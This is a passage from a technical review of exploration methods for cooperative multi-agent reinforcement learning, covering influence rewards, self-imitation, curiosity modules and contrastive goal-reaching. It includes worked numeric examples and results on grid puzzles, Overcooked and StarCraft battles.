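Wang and colleagues, who introduced Pass in 2019, had already rewarded influence in two other ways. Exploration via information-theoretic influence, or EITI, rewards agent $i$ for the mutual information between its own state and action and its teammate's next state:

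$$I(s^j_{t+1};\; s^i_t, a^i_t \mid s^j_t, a^j_t).$$

Conditioning on $s^j_t$ and $a^j_t$ removes everything that the teammate's own position and action already explain about its next step. Suppose that in Pass, agent 1 is on the switch one time in ten when agent 2 pushes at the door. Agent 2 then gets through one time in ten, and agent 1's position fully determines whether it does, so the influence is 0.33 nats. If agent 2 is elsewhere in the room, agent 1 has no influence on agent 2's next step. MACE measures influence over the rest of the episode, so it can also reward an agent for walking to the switch while its partner is still far from the door.

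Like plain mutual information, EITI doesn't account for whether an agent's influence is useful. In Secret-Room, it rewards the agents equally for all three doors, although only one leads to the target.

Exploration via decision-theoretic influence (EDTI) measures an agent's influence by value instead of information. It compares a teammate's expected return given what agent $i$ did with the expected return averaged over what agent $i$ might have done. The return includes task and intrinsic rewards. In Secret-Room, EDTI filtered out the doors that led nowhere useful.

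Wang and colleagues report strong results on Pass, Secret-Room, a box-pushing task and a larger island game. Both methods use the teammates' states and actions in training, and EDTI also uses their values, so independent learners can't use either one.

Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues (2025), in *PIMAEX*, combine several kinds of influence in one reward for agent $j$:

$$r_j = \sum_{k \ne j} \left[\alpha\, \mathrm{PI}_{j \to k} + \beta\, \mathrm{PI}_{j \to k}\, r_k + \gamma\, \mathrm{VI}_{j \to k}\right].$$

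$\mathrm{PI}$ measures how much agent $j$ changes agent $k$'s policy, and $\mathrm{VI}$ measures how much it changes the return that agent $k$ expects. The reward $r_k$ is agent $k$'s own, including its novelty bonus. Here $\gamma$ is a weight, not the discount factor. The $\beta$ term resembles the hindsight reward because it multiplies influence by what the teammate gained.

The agents influence each other through short messages, which each agent sends at every step and all of them receive as input at the next. An agent measures influence by comparing its policy with the policy it would have followed, on average, had the message been different. Unlike in MACE, the agents therefore communicate while acting as well as in training. Kölle and colleagues tested the method in an environment they designed with deceptive rewards, where it outperformed agents without the influence reward. However,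 sharing in their peers' intrinsic returns did not necessarily make the agents explore more.

### Other ways to measure a contribution

Mutual intrinsic reward, a method from Chen and colleagues, rewards an agent for the novelty of its teammates' observations without testing whether the agent caused that novelty. It adds little computation because it needs no model beyond the one that measures novelty, and it works with different novelty measures. On 15 maze tasks with doors, keys and switches, adding it to the novelty method DEIR raised the score on 14. Adding it to NovelD, another novelty method, raised the score on ten and lowered it on four, all small maps of 8 by 8 or 10 by 10 cells. On maps of 12 by 12 or larger with three agents, no method scored more than 0.11 out of a possible 2.

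Chen and colleagues warn that the reward may do harm on hard tasks that require no collaboration, and that it is poorly suited to actions that affect a teammate only much later. Holding a switch while a partner walks to a distant door is one example.

*Focusing influence.* Park, Lee and Han (2025), in *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measure influence on the world instead of on teammates. Their test puzzle has two agents and two boxes, and a box moves noticeably only when both agents push it together. Agents that explore separately push both boxes a little and neither one far enough. For each feature $d$ of the full state, such as a box's position, the team's influence is

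$$\mathrm{Inf}^d_t = \sum_i \left( \left|\hat s^d_{t+1} - s^d_t\right| - \mathbb{E}\left[\left|\hat s^d_{t+1} - s^d_t\right| \text{ when agent } i \text{ acts at random}\right] \right),$$

where $\hat s$ comes from a learned model of the environment. If both agents push a box forward by 1, and a random action would be the right push a quarter of the time, each agent adds 0.75 and the total is 1.5.

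A running trace, $e^d_t = \gamma e^d_{t-1} + \mathrm{Inf}^d_t$, records how long the team has kept working on the same feature, and the reward is

$$r_t = \sum_d w_d\, \mathrm{Inf}^d_t \max(e^d_{t-1}, 1).$$

With the numbers above and a weight of 1, the agents earn 1.5 for the first joint push, 2.25 for the second and about 4.5 for the third, so they earn more by staying with one box than by switching. The weights $w_d$ are larger for features that rarely change, such as the position of a box that nobody has moved.

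The agents failed the puzzle without either the trace or the weights, and solved it with both. Four other methods failed, including one that directed the agents' influence to the same features by hand. The method had the highest success rates of those tested on a football game and on StarCraft battles that rewarded only the outcome. In a battle between three units and five enemies, the weights were highest for the enemies' health, and the agents learned to pull enemies towards them and kill them one at a time. Each result comes from five runs. The method needs the full state and all the agents' actions during training. Park and colleagues combined it with QMIX.

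*Counterfactual likelihood.* Aydeniz and colleagues, whose rovers earn a reward for their individual part in the joint search, compare a rover's current observation with its previous one, given what the others see. The calculation runs as follows:

1. A fixed random network reduces each rover's observation to four numbers, and the lists for all rovers together describe the team's situation.
2. The algorithm finds how far away the nearest similar situations in the episode are, once for the actual situation and once with the rover's previous observation put back in.
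3. It takes the larger of the two distances and counts how many of the rover's own past observations lie within it, around the current observation and around the previous one.
4. It turns the two counts into likelihoods, and the difference between them into a positive reward of at most 5.

The paper describes the reward as higher when the rover's observation fits the team's behaviour better, but in the algorithm as written, the sign of the difference flips before the last step, so a rover earns more for an observation with fewer neighbours. The reward is about 2.0 with one neighbour around the current observation and nine around the previous one, and about 0.15 with the counts reversed. This is closer to a novelty bonus, with novelty measured at a scale that depends on the whole team.

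In the rover tests, the researchers also multiplied the reward by the value of a point of interest once a rover came close enough to observe it. This hint about the task may explain part of the gain over rovers with individual bonuses. The reward also outperformed individual bonuses over ten runs in three tests against a learning adversary, where agents had no such hint. Adding a share of the individual bonus often sped up learning, though it helped less when agents could earn a reward only through tight coordination. Aydeniz and colleagues expect the method to weaken with larger teams because its likelihood estimates become less accurate.

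| Method | Needed in training | Exchanged when acting | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | One number per teammate and step | Nothing | Grid puzzles, Overcooked, StarCraft | Better than either factor of the hindsight reward alone |
| EITI and EDTI | Teammates' states and actions, and for EDTI their values | Nothing | Pass, Secret-Room, box pushing, island game | EDTI ignores useless doors, EITI does not |
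| PIMAEX | Messages, peers' rewards | Messages | One game with deceptive rewards | Better than no influence reward |
| Mutual intrinsic reward | Teammates' novelty, central value function | Nothing | 15 mazes | Helped on most maps, hurt on some small ones |
| Focusing influence | Full state, all actions | Nothing | Box pushing, StarCraft, football | The only method to solve the box puzzle |
| Counterfactual likelihood | All observations, central value function | Nothing | Rovers, three games with an adversary | Better than individual bonuses |

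### Influence that does not serve the task

An agent can have a strong effect on its teammates without helping the team. *PMIC* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2022) shows this in a game in which two agents rescue one of three animals and must pick the same one. The payoffs resemble those of the climbing game: rescuing the first animal together gives the highest reward, but the agents receive a large penalty if one goes to the first animal and the other to the second. Two existing methods that maximise the mutual information between agents' behaviours settled on the second or third animal more often than a method that distinguishes good teamwork from bad. By the existing methods' measures, the agents' behaviour was sometimes more strongly correlated when they rescued the second or third animal than when they rescued the first.

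Li and colleagues store episodes with better returns than usual separately from the rest. The agents increase the mutual information between the state and their joint action in the better episodes and reduce it in the others.

*MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for the same problem at every step. It uses a learned model to simulate the next few steps under the agent's real action and under alternatives, and measures how much the teammates' future positions differ. It then multiplies this effect by a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the team's advantage, calculated from the task reward alone. When the step leaves the team worse off than expected, the gate lowers the reward for influence.

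The gate helps, but looking more than one step ahead helps more. In a pursuit task, the full method earned a return of 57.6, compared with 47.3 without the gate and 41.8 with only one step of lookahead. On three StarCraft maps, it won 88.8% of battles on average, compared with 84.4% without the gate, 82.5% with one step of lookahead, and 75.6% with no influence reward. With ten steps of lookahead, the win rate fell to 68.2% because the model's errors accumulated. Training used the full state and the joint action.

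Neither correction can work before the first success in a task like Pass. While every reward and value estimate is zero, the team's advantage is zero at each step, so the gate applies equally to all influence. The rule for the two stores of experience counts an episode as better only if its return is above the recent average. With all returns at zero, every episode counts as inferior, and the agents would start by breaking up whatever correlation they have.

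MACE does not depend on the task reward, so it can guide agents from the first episode, but it also rewards novelty that is useless for the task. In SecretRoom, an agent earns as much for letting its partner into a wrong room as into the target room. This does limited harm because, as the wrong rooms become familiar, $z$ falls and so does the reward for opening their doors. A lasting source of noise does not become familiar, so an agent could keep earning a reward for leading its teammate there.

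A team could use the hindsight reward until its first success and add a gate afterwards. Independent learners could base the gate on their own value functions, but this would give a noisier estimate of whether a step helped the team. None of these papers tests that combination.

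## Exploring with no messages at all

MACE works only if the agents can communicate during training. Without communication, an agent still has its own record of past episodes, whatever it can see of its teammates, and any goal its designer gave it. Researchers have built exploration methods on each of these, but their tests usually let agents share information in some other way, most often by giving several agents the same network.

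### Imitating one's own best episodes

In self-imitation, an agent tries to repeat what it did in its most successful episodes. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Independent Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, adapted this idea to teams. Each agent does the following by itself:

1. It stores every episode in an ordinary memory. It also offers the episode to a second, small memory, which keeps only the episodes with the highest returns.
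2. It trains a discriminator, a network that looks at an observation and an action and estimates the probability $D$ that they came from the small memory.
3. It calculates an imitation reward for each step, $r_{\text{imit}} = \log D - \log(1-D)$.
4. It updates its policy on the team reward plus $\lambda\, r_{\text{imit}}$, where the weight $\lambda$ grows during training because the stored episodes get better.

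The reward is 2.2 for a step that the discriminator attributes to the good episodes with probability 0.9, zero at probability 0.5, and -2.2 at probability 0.1. Hao and colleagues combined the two terms because each is biased when used alone. The term $-\log(1-D)$ is always positive, so an agent could increase its total reward by prolonging the episode. The term $\log D$ is always negative, so an agent could reduce its losses by ending the episode early.

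Because the agents share a reward, they all see the same return for an episode, rank it the same way and store it at the same time. After a success in Pass, one agent's memory would contain its walk to the left switch and its wait there, and the other's would contain its walk through the door. Each agent imitates its own half of the success, and the halves fit together because the agents recorded them at the same time.

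This protection weakens when the agents' roles differ from one stored success to another. If agent 1 held the left switch in one stored episode and agent 2 held it in another, each discriminator rewards both roles, and the agents can again choose roles that don't match.

Hao and colleagues tested the method on a rescue task in which two agents chase three moving animals and must catch the same one. The payoffs are nearly the same as in the climbing game, ranging from 11 when both agents catch the first animal to −30 when one catches the first and the other catches the second. An agent can hold an animal for eight steps without penalty while it waits for its partner. If the partner chooses at random among catching each of the three animals and catching nothing, an agent earns −12.25 on average by going for the first animal and 2.75 by going for the third.

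Over five runs, agents using DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, settled on the third animal, as did agents using MADDPG, which trains with a central value function. The self-imitating agents learned to rescue the first. Their small memory keeps the episodes worth 11 no matter how many other attempts lost 30, much as an optimistic Q-learner ignores low returns.

Like optimistic learning, the method can therefore be misled by lucky rewards. Hao and colleagues considered only tasks with deterministic rewards and left random rewards to future work.

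The agents also store pieces of episodes. Suppose the rewards in an episode are 0, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0 and −20. The total is −15, but the first four steps earned 5, and the agents can learn from those steps. If the only reward comes at the end, discounting gives the highest returns to the pieces closest to it. In Pass, the last 20 steps of a success have a discounted return of about 83, many times that of a full 300-step episode. The agents thus learn the end of the task first and work backwards. A small memory could fill up with such endings and lose the part in which one agent holds the first switch. Each agent cuts its pieces at random, so the agents' memories match exactly only if they draw the same random numbers.

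In StarCraft battles with five soldiers on each side, plain independent learners won 45% of their test battles, learners that imitated whole episodes won 85%, and learners that also imitated parts of episodes won 96%. With a mixed team of two ranged and three close-combat units, they won 23%, 76% and 87% respectively. COMA, a method with centralised training, had won 81% and 47% in its own paper. StarCraft units of the same type shared a network, whereas the rescue agents had separate ones.

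These results depend on rewards that random play can find. The rescuers can catch an animal together by chance, and the StarCraft memory starts with episodes in which the team killed only a few enemies. In Pass, all episodes rank equally until the first success, and the agents earn an imitation reward for repeating whichever ones happen to be in the memory. This narrows their search without guiding it toward success.

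Self-imitation is more useful just after the first success, because the agent can train on that success repeatedly, whereas an ordinary learner gains little from a single success. Another method would have to find the first one. *Match or Replay* (2026), which adds self-imitation to PPO, describes imitation and exploration as complementary, with earlier successes guiding the agent's later search.

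### Calibrating curiosity by watching teammates

An agent that can see its teammates can use their behaviour to judge which new observations deserve attention. *Wonder Wins Ways* introduces CERMIC, a module that does this without messages and can be added to an existing learning algorithm.

CERMIC gives the agent a short summary $X$ of its current situation and action. It trains the summary by the information-bottleneck principle, which asks for a summary that keeps what is useful for a prediction and drops the rest:

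$$\max\; I(X; S') - \alpha\, I(X; [S, A]).$$

Here $S$ is the agent's encoded observation, $A$ its action, $S'$ its next encoded observation, and $I$ is mutual information. The first term rewards a summary that helps predict the next observation. The second penalises detail about the present, weighted by $\alpha$. The summary leaves out random detail, such as television static, because it adds to the penalty without improving the prediction.

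Teammates affect how much detail the summary may keep. When a small network detects a teammate in view, the agent updates a graph of its estimates of each agent's state and the distances between agents. A second network turns the graph into a vector that represents the teammates' intentions. This vector shifts the measured amount of detail, which training keeps between a lower and an upper bound.

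The shift is weighted more heavily when the inferred intentions are consistent with those inferred a step earlier and with the reward that followed. Early in training the inferences are erratic, so the weight is low and teammates have little influence. A sparse reward is almost always zero, so until the first success the weight can measure only whether the inferred intentions are steady, not whether they serve the task.

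The intrinsic reward should ideally measure how much one step teaches the module, meaning how far the step changes what the module would believe about its own parameters. The researchers can't compute this directly, so they use

$$r^{\text{int}} = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}\left(p(x \mid s, a)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, 1)\right)},$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the difference between two probability distributions and $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ is the standard bell curve. If the summary is a single number with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the reward is about 0.90. If the summary follows the standard bell curve, it says nothing about the situation and the reward is zero.

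For a simplified linear model, the researchers prove that the ideal reward stays within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of a multiple of a well-studied exploration bonus, which shrinks as data accumulate. The proof doesn't guarantee that the reward they compute also shrinks, because that reward compares the summary with a fixed bell curve instead of with past experience.

CERMIC was tested on 15 tasks. Nine were simulated robot tasks from the VMAS suite, and four were games from Melting Pot, where rewards depend heavily on how agents respond to each other. The other two were battles from SMACv2, a version of SMAC with random starting positions and unit types. The agents trained on sparse rewards, but the scores below use the benchmarks' original rewards for VMAS and Melting Pot and win rates for SMACv2. ICES, another curiosity method, rewards individual contributions.

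| Task | MAPPO | MACE | ICES | CERMIC with QMIX | CERMIC with MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flocking (VMAS) | −0.37 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.06 |
| Transport (VMAS) | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Sampling (VMAS) | 21.8 | 28.1 | 25.5 | 27.2 | 25.4 |
| Stag hunt (Melting Pot) | 5.02 | 6.18 | 7.20 | 8.43 | 7.11 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (Melting Pot) | 4.93 | 5.52 | 5.42 | 5.02 | 6.74 |
| Protoss, five against five (SMACv2) | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
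| Zerg, five against five (SMACv2) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.48 |

One of the two CERMIC versions had the best score on 11 of the 15 tasks and tied for the best on another. Neither version was best on every task, so a designer would have to know which to choose. The gains were largest on Melting Pot and smallest on SMACv2.

A second comparison isolates the effect of watching teammates in a task where a team balances an object. As the team grew from two agents to eight, each agent's contribution rose from 14.4 to 17.3 with CERMIC, but went from 12.3 to 12.1 with a curiosity method that ignores teammates' intentions.

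These tests don't show that CERMIC helps independent learners, because MAPPO and QMIX both use centralised training and the researchers report no version with IPPO. They also don't state whether the agents share parameters, but their algorithm sets up a single actor-critic network and then loops over the agents, which suggests that they do. An appendix describes how to pre-train the detector and the graph with the teammates' true states and positions, which an independent learner never sees. Agents with pre-trained modules learned significantly faster, and the researchers attribute the others' slow start to the difficulty of inferring intentions from partial observations.

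The tasks also provide little evidence about the search for a first success. MAPPO, trained only on wins and losses with no exploration aid, won 61% and 44% of the SMACv2 battles, so it had already found wins to learn from by chance. In the MACE version of Pass, an agent can't see its partner, so CERMIC would have no behaviour to make inferences from.

### Aiming at a goal

If a designer can describe success, agents can be given that description as a goal and need no novelty bonus. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025) call their version of this approach independent contrastive reinforcement learning (ICRL). In a StarCraft-like battle, every agent receives the same goal of reducing the enemies' total health to zero and tries to make that outcome as likely as possible.

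The agent has a critic, which scores how well an action leads to a given outcome. One network, $\phi$, turns the agent's observation and action into a point in an abstract space, and another, $\psi$, turns an outcome $g$ into a point in the same space. The score is the negative distance between them:

$$f(o, a, g) = -\lVert \phi(o,a) - \psi(g) \rVert.$$

The critic learns from a matching game. The algorithm takes a batch of steps from past episodes, usually 256, and pairs each step with an outcome that the same agent reached later in the same episode. For each step, the critic has to pick the right outcome from all those in the batch. The loss for step $i$ is

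$$-\log \frac{e^{f(o_i, a_i, g_i)}}{\sum_j e^{f(o_i, a_i, g_j)}},$$

and a second term swaps the roles, so the critic also picks the right step for each outcome. Suppose a batch has three outcomes, and the correct one lies at distance 1 from the step while the wrong ones lie at distances 3 and 4. The critic then gives the correct outcome a probability of 0.84, and the loss is 0.17. If the correct outcome were at distance 3 and a wrong one at distance 1, the loss would be 2.17, and training would pull the correct outcome closer and push the wrong ones away.

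After enough training, the score reflects how much more likely an outcome is after an action than in general. If low enemy health follows 30% of the times an agent shoots from a given position but only 10% of all steps, shooting there has a score $\log 3 \approx 1.1$ higher than an action that makes no difference. The policy learns to choose actions with a high score for the goal.

Failures also provide training data. If a team loses a battle after reducing the enemies to 40% health, the episode still shows which actions lead to that outcome. The algorithm labels the episode with the outcome the team reached, whatever the team was aiming for, which is known as hindsight relabelling. A reward-driven learner gets nothing from the same episode because its reward was zero.

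### Why the agents explore before they succeed

ICRL has no exploration bonus, yet its agents improve before their first win. Nimonkar and colleagues observed the agents at several points in training on a map with two ranged and three close-combat units on each side. At first the agents ran from the enemy and died at the edge of the map. Before their first win, they tried several ways of fleeing and then learned to stand still and shoot. By four million steps they all fired at the same enemy and lured enemies around while staying just out of the enemies' range. IPPO agents behaved more or less randomly throughout.

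The period before the first win was short. In a separate comparison on this map, ICRL already won 8% of battles on average after one million steps.

Following earlier work with single agents, Nimonkar and colleagues give two conditions for this kind of exploration. The critic must learn how situations lead to one another, using two separate networks as above, and the agents must aim at one distant goal instead of many easier ones. The researchers know of no theory that explains the effect.

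The networks are plausibly generalising. A critic that has seen total enemy health of 90%, 80% and 70% probably treats 0% as further in the same direction, so it rates actions that lower the enemies' health as progress towards the goal even though no agent has reached it. Using total health as the outcome would then give the agents a hint, much like the usual SMAC reward for damage.

Nimonkar and colleagues tested the related concern that choosing the outcome feature gives their method extra information. They replaced total health with the agent's whole observation and gave the agents one example of a goal, in which every enemy's health was zero and all other entries came from an arbitrary earlier state. The agents did even better than with total health. This makes the extra information less important, although the example still includes the enemies' health.

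Two further tests show that neither added randomness nor relabelling alone explains ICRL's success. MAPPO won no battles in five runs with action noise, an entropy bonus or noise in the network's parameters. After eight million steps, ICRL won 82% of battles, compared with 31% for a version with one network in place of the two encoders, 38% for an agent that only copied the actions that had led to each outcome, and none for a standard method that relabels failed episodes.

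### Results in battles and on a walking robot

Nimonkar and colleagues ran most of their tests in SMAX, a fast reimplementation of SMAC-style battles. ICRL received the goal, while the other methods received only a reward of 1 for winning. The table gives each method's best win rate during training, averaged over five runs.

| Battle | ICRL | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three marines on each side | 94% | 36% | 0% |
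| Two stalkers and three zealots on each side | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Eight marines on each side | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| Six hydralisks against eight zealots | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Three stalkers against five zealots | 95% | 0% | 0% |

MAPPO's 36% has a standard deviation of 49 percentage points. Two runs at 90% and three at zero would give these figures, which fits the researchers' remark that a lucky early win sometimes gave MAPPO enough to learn from. On the second map, they also compared ICRL with MASER, a method for sparse rewards that gives each agent intermediate goals drawn from past experience. After five million steps, ICRL won 60% of battles and MASER won almost none.

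ICRL's advantage was smaller in SMACv2. It learned faster than MAPPO on both maps, but MAPPO ended with the higher average win rate with five agents, while ICRL did with ten. The researchers suspect that random starting positions already make agents explore more widely, which would help the reward-driven methods.

The limb-control test used a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. Four agents each controlled the two joints of one leg and observed only the nearest other agents. They had to walk the robot to a target drawn at random from a disc with a radius of 10 metres. In episodes of 1,000 steps, ICRL kept the robot within half a metre of the target for an average of 271 steps, compared with 7 steps for IPPO.

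A single agent controlling all eight joints with the same contrastive method began to succeed after about two million steps, compared with one million for the four agents, but it later overtook them. Nimonkar and colleagues explain that each leg's agent searches a much smaller set of policies, which speeds up learning but rules out some of the best solutions.

In a simpler game, several predators chase a faster prey and earn a reward of 10 for each touch. With three predators, ICRL averaged a return of 4,705 and IPPO averaged 3,643. With six, ICRL averaged 16,294 and IPPO averaged 5,159.

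### One network under the name "independent"

The agents in ICRL share one policy network, one critic and one store of experience, so they are not independent learners in the strict sense. In Amato's terms, this amounts to centralised training. The critic takes only one agent's observation and action as input at a time, but it is trained on every agent's data and converges to an average over the agents. The goal also describes an outcome for the whole team. Nimonkar and colleagues report no variant in which the agents have separate networks. They did test whether agents can still specialise with a shared network, and found that performance fell when they removed the unit types from the observations.

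The method doesn't require sharing. The algorithm already pairs each step with an outcome from the same agent's episode, and an agent could also draw the mismatched outcomes from its own past. Each agent in a team of eight would then have an eighth of the data, and no experiment shows whether the early exploration would still occur with so little data.

Each agent must also be able to recognise progress towards the team's goal from its own observation, which is a harder condition to meet. Nimonkar and colleagues assume agents can do this, but acknowledge that it isn't true in general. They also prove that agents pursuing the goal separately maximise a lower bound on the team's objective. However, the proof covers outcomes computed from all agents' observations, while their algorithm uses outcomes computed from each agent's own observation.

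The assumption is reasonable in a battle, because every hit by any agent lowers the enemy's total health. It is not reasonable in the MACE version of Pass, because an agent can observe at most its own part of the team's goal, which is its position in the target room. Until an agent has been there, the outcomes in its data most similar to that goal are probably the cells along the dividing wall. Both agents would then gather at the closed door, and neither would have a reason to stand on the switch. The tests include no task of this kind.

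*Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* suggests that contrastive learning can work with separate networks. Each agent's temporal-distance bonus comes from a network trained with a similar contrastive loss on only that agent's trajectories.

The IPPO version of the method limits exploration with a budget. At each step, the algorithm compares the task advantage with the agent's novelty surplus, which is the novelty it can still expect minus its remaining budget. The agent learns from the objective with the smaller value. If the task advantage is −1 and the novelty surplus is 3, it learns from the task. If the task advantage is 0.5 and the novelty surplus is −2, it learns from novelty.

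The novelty measure worked best when it used only an agent's own state, such as its position. Measures that used the agent's full observation did worse, which the researchers attribute to the teammates' changing behaviour. Measures that used the team's joint state also did worse, because distances are hard to estimate in so large a space.

The budgets require a little coordination. After each round, the algorithm takes the parallel episodes whose task return beat a running reference, picks the one with the highest total novelty across all agents, and moves each agent's budget towards what it earned there. If every return is zero, no episode beats the reference and the budgets never grow. When the researchers held the budgets at their starting values, the agents stopped exploring. In a task like Pass, this update rule, which protects coordination the team has already learned, would therefore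 keep the agents from searching for their first success.

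## How the methods perform on grid puzzles, Overcooked and StarCraft

Agents in Pass cooperate in only one way, with one holding a switch while the other walks through a door. Jiang and colleagues also tested MACE on two larger grid puzzles, three kitchens from the cooking game Overcooked and three StarCraft battles from SMAC. They changed the rules of the kitchens and battles to make the rewards sparse, so the scores can't be compared with those in other papers that use the same games.

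### The grid puzzles

SecretRoom has two agents on the same 30 by 30 grid as Pass. Three small rooms lie behind the wall, and only one is the target. The switch in the large left-hand room opens all three doors, and each small room has a switch that opens its own door. The agents need the same four steps as in Pass, but they earn nothing if they complete them in a wrong room.

MultiRoom has three agents, four switches and five doors, and the agents open the way in stages:

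1. One agent holds switch 1, and another goes through door 1 into the room with switch 2.
2. An agent on switch 2 opens door 3, and another goes through it into the room with switch 4.
3. An agent on switch 4 opens door 2, and another enters the target room.
4. An agent on switch 3 opens doors 4 and 5, and the other two enter the target room.

The time limit, reward and type of observations are the same as in Pass. Three agents on 900 cells have about 729 million possible combinations of positions, 900 times as many as two agents.

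### The kitchens

In Overcooked, two cooks fetch ingredients, make soup in a pot and carry it to a serving area. In the usual version, they earn 20 points for each soup they deliver within a fixed time. Much of the research on the game is about playing with unfamiliar partners. For example, *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent that adapts to a new partner from a few episodes of play.

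Jiang and colleagues use Overcooked to study exploration. In their three kitchens, a counter separates the cooks. The left cook can reach the tomatoes and the serving area, and the right cook can reach the dishes and the pot. To make and serve a soup, the left cook puts a tomato on the counter. The right cook picks it up, cooks it, fills a dish and puts the dish on the counter for the left cook to serve. This takes at least nine uses of the "interact" action, almost all in a fixed order.

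Jiang and colleagues made three changes to the game:

- **Cooking time:** a soup is ready at once instead of after 20 steps.
- **Length:** the episode ends when the cooks serve one soup, which earns 100, or after 300 steps.
- **Sight:** in the kitchens called Base and Narrow, each cook sees only the items in its own half and on the counter.

In Narrow, the cooks can pass items only across the middle of the counter. The third kitchen, Large, is bigger, and the cooks see everything in it because they had trouble learning with restricted sight in early experiments.

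In Overcooked, the cooks cooperate by handing things over. A cook can walk away once it has put the tomato down, whereas an agent in Pass must stay on the switch. The partner also sees the tomato arrive, so its local novelty can reflect the help directly. As the researchers intended, the cooks' restricted view makes it harder for each of them to judge how novel the team's situation is. It probably doesn't make the finished policy much more complicated, because the left cook can see the soup when it appears on the counter and doesn't need to know what is in the pot.

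### The battles

In SMAC, the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. Units see only what is near them and can't send messages. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) divides the 14 battles into those with equal sides, those where the enemy has extra units, and those that require a particular trick. In the corridor battle, for example, six units have to block a narrow passage against 24 attackers. Agents often need to focus their fire (kill enemies one at a time) or kite (lure an enemy into a chase while staying out of its reach).

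Jiang and colleagues chose three battles: two marines against one zealot (2m_vs_1z), three marines against three (3m), and eight against eight (8m). Marines shoot from a distance, while zealots fight at close range. They replaced the usual reward with 200 for a win. In 3m and 8m, they added 10 for each enemy killed to make learning easier. A losing team can still earn a reward in these two battles, so their rewards are less sparse than those in 2m_vs_1z or the grid puzzles.

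### MACE and its parts

In the main comparison, each agent had its own network and trained with IPPO on the task reward plus one of four exploration rewards: local novelty, summed novelty, local novelty with the influence reward, or full MACE.

| Task | Runs | Local novelty | Summed novelty | Local novelty and influence | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 5 | Fails | Better than local | Better than local | Best |
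| SecretRoom, MultiRoom | 8 each | Fails | Better than local | Better than local | Best |
| Three kitchens | 8 each | Below MACE | Better than local with influence | Below summed | Best |
| 2m_vs_1z | 8 | Learns nothing | Below MACE | Below MACE | Best |
| 3m | 8 | Three runs reach a 100% win rate | Below MACE | Below MACE | Best |
| 8m | 8 | Poor | Below MACE | Below MACE | Best |

In the battles, "best" means that MACE learned faster or won more often.

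A local novelty bonus fails where one agent's discoveries depend on what another is doing, as in the StarCraft map 2m_vs_1z. In 3m, each marine can fire without help, and the bonus alone was sometimes enough. It did poorly in 8m, although a marine's shots there depend just as little on its teammates. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the gap between local and joint novelty widens as the team grows, but they tested no team larger than eight.

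With so few runs, the size of these differences is uncertain. Three successes in eight runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 9% to 76%. If two methods were equally reliable, a gap at least as large as three successes in eight runs versus seven in eight would arise by chance about one time in eight. The failure of local novelty is more certain, because it happened in every puzzle and in 21 runs altogether.

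Each result is also an average over runs that may have either succeeded or failed completely. In 3m, the average win rate with local novelty was about 37.5%, but that was not the win rate of a typical run.

### MACE against other methods

MASER failed on all three grid puzzles, as IPPO and MAPPO did, although it trains centrally and has its own exploration method. Jiang and colleagues found this surprising and suggest that MASER's default settings, which they kept, are tailored to SMAC. They did tune MACE on the puzzles, trying three values of the influence weight and using the best.

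The StarCraft battle 2m_vs_1z is a fairer test of MASER, since MASER's settings come from SMAC. Over eight runs, MACE won more often than MASER there, while IPPO and MAPPO didn't learn a working strategy.

CMAE, the centralised method with shared goals, needs far less experience than MACE on Pass and SecretRoom. Jiang and colleagues relied on CMAE's published results and did not run it. They mapped MACE's rewards in Pass up to update 1,000, or 38 million steps, so they trained MACE for at least 13 times as many steps as CMAE.

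One further experiment tested MACE with SMAC's usual reward on 3s_vs_5z, a map where three ranged units have to kite five zealots. MACE clearly outperformed plain IPPO over eight runs but won only slightly more often than IPPO with summed novelty, so most of the gain came from novelty and little from the influence reward.

In this experiment, the usual reward adds up to at most 20 per battle, so Jiang and colleagues also cut all the exploration rewards to a tenth of their size. In their sparse tasks, summed novelty has no separate weight, so the balance between exploring and finishing depends on the size of the reward for success. Changing that reward from 100 to 10 would also change the strength of exploration.

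### Independent PPO on the standard battles

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested IPPO on 16 SMAC maps with the usual reward, against the game's AI at its strongest setting. The table compares their median win rates after 10 million steps with the rates another team reported for MAPPO.

| Battle | Units on each side | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 3 against 3 | 100% | 99.9% |
| 2m_vs_1z | 2 against 1 | 100% | 100% |
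| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 8 against 9 | 90% | 80% |
| corridor | 6 against 24 | 80% | 0% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 against 8 | 60% | 9% |

The comparison between research teams could reflect differences in their software or tuning, so Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also gave their own agents a value function that sees the full state. Performance fell substantially on several hard maps. They suggest the reason is that the full state is larger and may include information irrelevant to the task.

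These results are the main evidence that independent learning works in large battles, but the agents shared their networks, and the researchers adjusted some settings for each map. IPPO learned nothing on 2m_vs_1z in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues. The two experiments differ in reward, parameter sharing and StarCraft version, so they don't show how much each difference matters. The reward probably matters most, because QMIX also failed when Liu and colleagues changed only the reward.

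### Battles that agents can win from memory

In most SMAC battles, the units start in the same places every time and there is little randomness. Ellis and colleagues tested whether agents need to see the battle at all by training agents that observed only the time step and their own ID number. These agents could learn little more than a fixed sequence of actions.

On four maps, these blind agents did as well under MAPPO as agents that could see, and on several others they still won often. The researchers trained a good blind policy with MAPPO or QMIX on all but four maps. Three of those four are 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor and 6h_vs_8z, the hard maps on which IPPO did better than MAPPO, so memorised sequences don't explain IPPO's advantage there.

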